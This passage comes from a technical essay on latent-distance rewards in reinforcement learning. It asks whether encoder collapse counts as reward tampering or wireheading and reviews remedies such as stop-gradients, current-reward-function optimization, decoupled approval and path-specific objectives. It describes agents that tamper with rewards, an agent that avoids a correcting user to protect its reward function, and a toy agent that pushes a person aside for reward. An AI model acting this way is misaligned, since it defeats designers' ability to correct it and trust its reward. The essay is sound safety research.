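They also compare maps of latent distance in a maze. Both methods' distances reflect paths around the walls, but DCP's region of small distances follows the correct corridor more closely. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that training corrects DCP's embedding when it drifts, because the actor relies on it. But their pseudocode stops the actor's gradient at the encoders, so any correction would have to come through the data the actor collects.

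Other agents also keep the critic's gradient out of the encoder. Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) argue in *MSPR* that a critic's errors can damage an encoder that learns from them. Their agent learns from fixed recordings, and its encoder receives no gradient from the actor or the critic. The encoder instead learns by predicting the next embedding, the return and the recorded action. A target encoder with a stop-gradient supplies the next embedding to prevent collapse.

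They report the following success rates (%) on OGBench. The figures for the two older methods come from earlier publications, and on image tasks MSPR had an advantage because its input was three frames at a time instead of one.

| Task | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL | MSPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a large maze | 39 | 86 | 48 |
| Ant in a large maze | 83 | 75 | 98 |
| Ant in a large maze, from images | 84 | 0 | 81 |
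| Move one cube | 19 | 5 | 65 |
| Move one cube, from images | 31 | 41 | 82 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Average of 12 tasks with numerical states | 33 | 32 | 67 |
| Average of 5 tasks with images | 44 | 10 | 68 |

Contrastive RL reached 84% success on the image-based maze, which would be hard to explain if its encoder had collapsed. It scored low on cubes and puzzles, and quasimetric RL scored zero on the image-based maze. These low scores could have many causes, and success rates alone can't identify them.

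Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues also ran their actor-critic without the predictive encoder, letting the actor and the critic each learn features from their own losses. This version averaged 46% on the 12 numerical tasks, compared with 67% for the full agent. The gap is evidence that predictive losses can train better features, although the full agent also used one shared encoder instead of two separate ones. The comparison doesn't test reward collapse, because the reward came from the recordings.

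Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues describe a failure that closely resembles a collapsed goal. In the image-based mazes, their agent sometimes stops at a place in another part of the maze that looks almost identical to the goal, and the critic gives that place a high value. The resemblance is already present in the camera images, and no actor or critic gradient had reached the encoder.

Contrastive RL can also fail because its encoder is sensitive to irrelevant details. Eysenbach and colleagues tested an agent that pushed an object to its goal in 78% of trials. When they changed the table from white to yellow, the agent's success rate fell to zero.

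## Whether this is the agent tampering with its own reward

An agent whose reward rises because its encoder shrank looks like an agent that has tampered with its reward. Whether it has depends partly on which problem the training program was solving. Write the expected total reward as

J(π, e) = −E Σ‖e(s_t) − e(g)‖

where π is the policy, e is the encoder, and the average E runs over the states that π visits. If the encoder stays fixed at e₀, training looks for the policy that maximises J(π, e₀), and the total improves only if the policy reaches states that e₀ places nearer the goal. If training can change both, it looks for the pair (π, e) that maximises J(π, e).

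With a pure distance reward, the total reward cannot exceed 0. A constant encoder gives 0 for every policy, so it is optimal for the joint problem regardless of the policy. An encoder can also reach 0 without mapping every state to the same point. If the robot never touches the cup, the encoder only has to give the starting view and the goal view the same encoding, and it can keep all other states apart.

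The data path gives a different problem. Let E(π) be the encoder that results from training on the images π collects. Maximising J(π, E(π)) searches over policies alone, but it can have the same bad solution. In the earlier door example, a robot that leaves the door closed ends up with an encoder that doesn't distinguish open from closed, so its total is 0. A robot that practises opening the door gets a lower total, because its encoder does distinguish them and every step before the door opens subtracts from the total.

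### What the definitions require

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a designer intended from the reward function the program uses. The designer relies on conditions that keep the two aligned, such as the agent not changing the source code. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences that function by breaking one of these conditions.

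Their example is a grid where the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent can step on one tile to flip the sign of the reward for rocks and on another to flip it for diamonds. The agent that gets the most reward sets both to +1 and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues separately define tampering with the reward function's input. The agent does this when it changes how its observations relate to the facts that matter, beyond the range the designer allowed for, such as by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. They exclude "gaming", in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the process that computes it.

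Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use the older word. It comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation. For an artificial agent, they define wireheading as corrupting its own internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. They list six things an agent's action might corrupt:

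- the reward signal, or the function that produces it;
- the observation, or the function that produces it;
- the agent's belief about the world, or the rule that updates it.

Their formal test compares the policies of two kinds of agent. A "dualistic" agent's actions affect only the outside world, while a partially embedded agent's actions can also affect some of its own parts. An agent is wirehead-vulnerable if being able to affect those parts changes its set of policies in every environment that they class as non-simple. They also simulated several of the six cases on a small grid, with a tile that corrupts the relevant part. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on that tile.

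Other writers use different definitions. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits "wireheading" to direct interference with the reward signal and lists changes to the reward function separately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term for any manipulation of the measurement process and treats wireheading as one form of reward hacking.

### Where a shared encoder fits

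A latent-distance reward resembles a design that Everitt and colleagues discuss as a remedy for input tampering, in which a fixed reward function reads the agent's internal belief about the world. This is a closer match than counting the encoder's weights as part of the reward function, though one could do that too. Everitt and colleagues note that the model that produces the beliefs can change through tampering or through "further training", and that either can reverse what the reward encourages. For example, one model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent it as (0.1, 0.9).

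A latent-distance reward is unaffected by this change if the program re-encodes the goal with the new model. If the goal is (1, 0) under the old model and (0, 1) under the new one, the distance is 0.14 both times, because the state and the goal have switched coordinates together. If the program instead keeps the old goal vector, as RIG does, the distance jumps to 1.27. Re-encoding the goal does not restore distances lost to shrinking.

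Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, warned that basing the objective on the agent's inner state does not guarantee that the agent will avoid wireheading. Some objectives of this kind directly favour self-delusion.

The definitions give different answers for the four paths:

| Path | What changes the encoder | Does this process favour higher reward? | Is it tampering? |
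|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Gradient of the reward | Yes | Only if a weight update counts as an action |
| Actor | Gradient of the actor's loss | It favours higher predicted value | Only if a weight update counts as an action |
| Critic | Gradient of the prediction loss | Not in itself, and it can even stretch distances | No, although the reward may end up wrong |
| Data | The agent's choice of what to look at, then encoder training | Only if later rewards give credit to those choices | It can be |

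On the reward path, the encoder can collapse while training on a fixed set of old recordings. No action by the agent leads to that collapse, so it meets neither definition as written. On the data path, the agent's actions do lead to the collapse. The definition from Everitt and colleagues doesn't require intent, so the behavior of a robot that never opens the door may meet it if the designer was relying on the robot to collect varied images.

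Majha and colleagues go further and say that any embedded agent that acts on something other than the outside state is wireheading. Taken literally, this includes every agent that trains its reward encoder on its own images, even DRAG, whose encoder improved as it explored. They acknowledge that their definition may wrongly include desirable cases, such as an agent that improves how it collects data.

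### Tampering, training or a bad loss?

The argument for calling gradient-driven collapse tampering is that optimization could have raised the reward by moving the cup, but instead changed the encoder that measures the cup's position. The designer is left with a high reward and an unfinished task, just as if the robot had covered its camera. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether the change came from a motor command or a weight update, since the same program uses both to raise the same reward.

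It is also hard to separate the agent from the training algorithm when both run together. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes optimizing actions from optimizing the agent, and points out that both happen at once in an agent that never stops learning. Someone could even design an agent whose available actions include rewriting its own weights. If that agent took a gradient step on its encoder, the step would meet the published definitions of tampering, even though an ordinary training program does exactly the same arithmetic. Tampering does not require foresight either, and Everitt and colleagues leave open whether it requires advanced causal reasoning.

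Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) come close to this view when discussing recommendation algorithms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They often consider it a form of cheating when an algorithm makes its users more predictable instead of predicting them better, because the algorithm has changed the task.

The case against calling this tampering is that the agent did nothing to cause it. The actor may have made the same push before and after the encoder shrank. The training algorithm changed the encoder's weights, and would have done so even if the actor's output had never been executed. Calling it tampering also suggests that the policy has learned to seek reward instead of doing the task, but that is a claim about how it would behave in new situations, and collapse is not evidence for it.

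*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to distinguish this collapse from an agent tampering with its own reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin becomes better at noticing and moving trash. It has no automatic reason to press the button that delivers the reward, even if it understands what the button does, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button.

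Turner's test can't be run on a fully collapsed latent reward, because every state gives the same reward and the agent never has to choose between reward and the task.

A 2023 note restricts his essay to model-free policy gradients, which use reward as a number that scales an update. On the reward path, however, training differentiates the reward itself and updates the encoder's weights to increase it. Reward is therefore the target of that update, whatever the policy has learned to pursue. *When is reward ever the optimization target* also reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is a clear candidate.

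One can also say that the designer wrote the wrong loss and the optimizer minimised it correctly. A constant encoder is among the best solutions to the joint problem, and training moved toward it. SimSiam's encoder collapsed in the same way when Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, although SimSiam has no actions, reward or agent. An explanation that covers both systems without mentioning agency is simpler than one that requires tampering in one of them.

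On this view, the places where gradients stop are part of the specification. Krueger and colleagues note that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps specify the means. For example, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of a learning algorithm that receive the same feedback, but one lacks a correction for how often it samples each action. That version can converge to tampering, so the feedback alone does not determine what the algorithm optimizes.

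This account fits the reward path best, because the fault is in the loss, where the designer can find and repair it. It fits the data path less well, because a reconstruction loss for the encoder and a distance reward for the policy can each be reasonable and still interact in a way that leaves the door closed.

Stopping gradients or freezing the encoder resembles a defence against tampering, even if no agent was tampering. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, wireheading calls for architectures in which agents cannot control their reward signals, whereas other reward hacking needs different solutions. Both repairs are architectural changes of this kind.

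### Judging plans by the present reward function

Current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, is a way to design agents that have no reason to corrupt their future rewards. When such an agent plans at time k, it scores every future state with the reward function it has at time k:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Here Θ stands for the parameters of the reward function, which for a latent-distance reward include the encoder's weights. Suppose a cup is 20 cm from its mark and an encoder weight is 0.1. One plan pushes the cup 10 cm closer, while another leaves the cup where it is but somehow lowers the weight to 0.01.

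| Plan | Later reward per step, by the later encoder | Later reward per step, by the present encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Push the cup 10 cm | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Leave the cup, shrink the encoder | −0.2 | −2.0 |

An agent prefers to shrink the encoder if it judges its options by the rewards it will actually receive, but prefers to push if it judges them by its present reward function.

There are two versions of this agent. One considers that changing its reward function will change its later actions, so it may try to protect the present function, even from corrections. In a diamond grid where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, this version avoids the user who would correct the function and gathers rocks. The other version plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

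A stop-gradient is most like this second version. Both treat the reward's parameters as constants when computing an improvement, and neither prevents those parameters from changing afterwards. Both also have the drawback that a policy trained on the current encoder may have to unlearn some of its behaviour when the encoder changes.

But they hold the parameters constant in different calculations. A stop-gradient removes a derivative from one weight update. Current-reward-function optimization removes a consequence from the evaluation of an action. An agent can therefore have either protection without the other:

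- With every gradient blocked, an action that leads to a worse encoder can still earn credit if the program computes later rewards with that encoder.
- A planner can score all its actions with the present encoder while its loss trains that encoder to shrink distances. UPN's planning loss would do this if it trained the networks.

A comment under *Clarifying wireheading terminology* objects that ordinary reinforcement learning already evaluates actions with its current value function, and that whether it rejects wireheading depends on what that function contains. The objection is fair for a single decision, but over many updates the critic also learns from rewards produced by a changed encoder, so the value function can come to assign higher values to the actions that preceded the change.

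Because the encoder is shared, the agent's later actions also depend on it, so the planner must assume that the present encoder will supply the inputs for those actions too. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption in their belief-based version and show that the agent then has no instrumental goal to influence the model behind its beliefs. Their result also assumes that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Further training could still make the beliefs useless, and the reward function must be able to infer task progress from them.

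### When blocked gradients leave an incentive

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if enough training would lead the algorithm to act on it. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which learning algorithms reveal the incentive.

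In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if only the current step matters. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later, which it is not supposed to do.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

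| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward at the current step, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and defect.

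Simple gradient-based learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. That often changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often sacrificed present performance for future performance, even though the loss and rewards had not changed.

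Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the second test even without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time despite a discount factor of zero. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation between consecutive actions. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so its estimate for cooperation comes mostly from steps that followed cooperation and gave higher rewards.

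Both mechanisms could affect a latent-distance reward. If 20 copies of an agent all leave the cup 10 cm from its mark, and their encoder weights vary by chance between 0.09 and 0.11, their rewards range from −0.9 to −1.1. Selecting by reward then keeps the copies with the smallest weights. Repeating this would shrink the weights even if every stop-gradient worked. A team that chooses among training runs by latent reward favors small weights in the same way.

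Correlation could matter when a program recomputes stored rewards. If the encoder comes to represent open and closed doors identically, every stored step beside a closed door gets full reward. The critic then learns to value waiting there, without estimating how waiting affected the encoder.

Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, a remedy that rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the effects of each learner's actions fall on the next one. It brought undesirable behaviour close to normal levels in the small tests, with some exceptions, but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased both accuracy and the drift in users' interests. For robots, rotation would have to include the encoders, because if all the robots shared one encoder, each would still benefit from the distances it had helped to shrink.

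### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval, the method of Uesato and colleagues, separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for a score on the other, and the score makes only the scored action more or less likely.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to push the cup, which deserves a score of 1, or to knock the camera, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever score the robot receives. Under a standard policy gradient with one adjustable weight, the expected update is −1.0, which makes knocking the camera more likely. With decoupling, the extra 5 is equally likely to be added to either action's score, so it cancels out on average and the expected update is +0.25, the same as without tampering.

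Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the feedback passed through physical blocks that the agent could move. The task was to collect apples and unlock a door.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
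| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows are the policy-gradient versions. The results are averages over two training runs, with a network trained on the true rewards in place of a human judge. Most of the improvement came from using approval, which covers an action's long-term consequences and so lets the agent ignore future feedback. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

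The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, but a shrinking encoder multiplies scores instead. If it shrinks all distances equally, the update above becomes 0.25w, which has the right direction but shrinks toward zero as w does. If it shrinks some axes more than others, the scores can rank actions wrongly. Decoupling would stop the robot from earning credit for merging the embeddings of open and closed doors, but it wouldn't separate them once they had merged. "Open the door" and "leave it closed" would then get the same score, so decoupling couldn't teach the robot to prefer one.

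### Leaving the encoder out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and it is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. They train the agent only on those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

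In their toy example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

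To apply this to a latent-distance reward, one would treat the encoder as delicate and score the policy with an encoder that the policy's actions could not have influenced. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to choose a substitute for a delicate variable. The simplest is to keep its present value, and they classify current-reward-function optimization as an example. A more principled choice is the value it would have had under a trusted reference policy. For a robot, that means training the reward encoder on images collected by the reference policy, while the policy's own encoder can keep learning from new images.

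But removing an incentive doesn't remove the side effects of ordinary behaviour. When Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, users' interests still drifted, though less than without it, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

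An encoder trained on the agent's own images often isn't stable in this sense. RIG's encoder never learned to represent the far side of a maze that its agent had failed to explore, which can happen even if the agent has no incentive to avoid exploring. Data from a reference policy also misses parts of the environment. If that policy moves at random and almost never opens the door, training on its data would produce the same merged encoder as in the door example.
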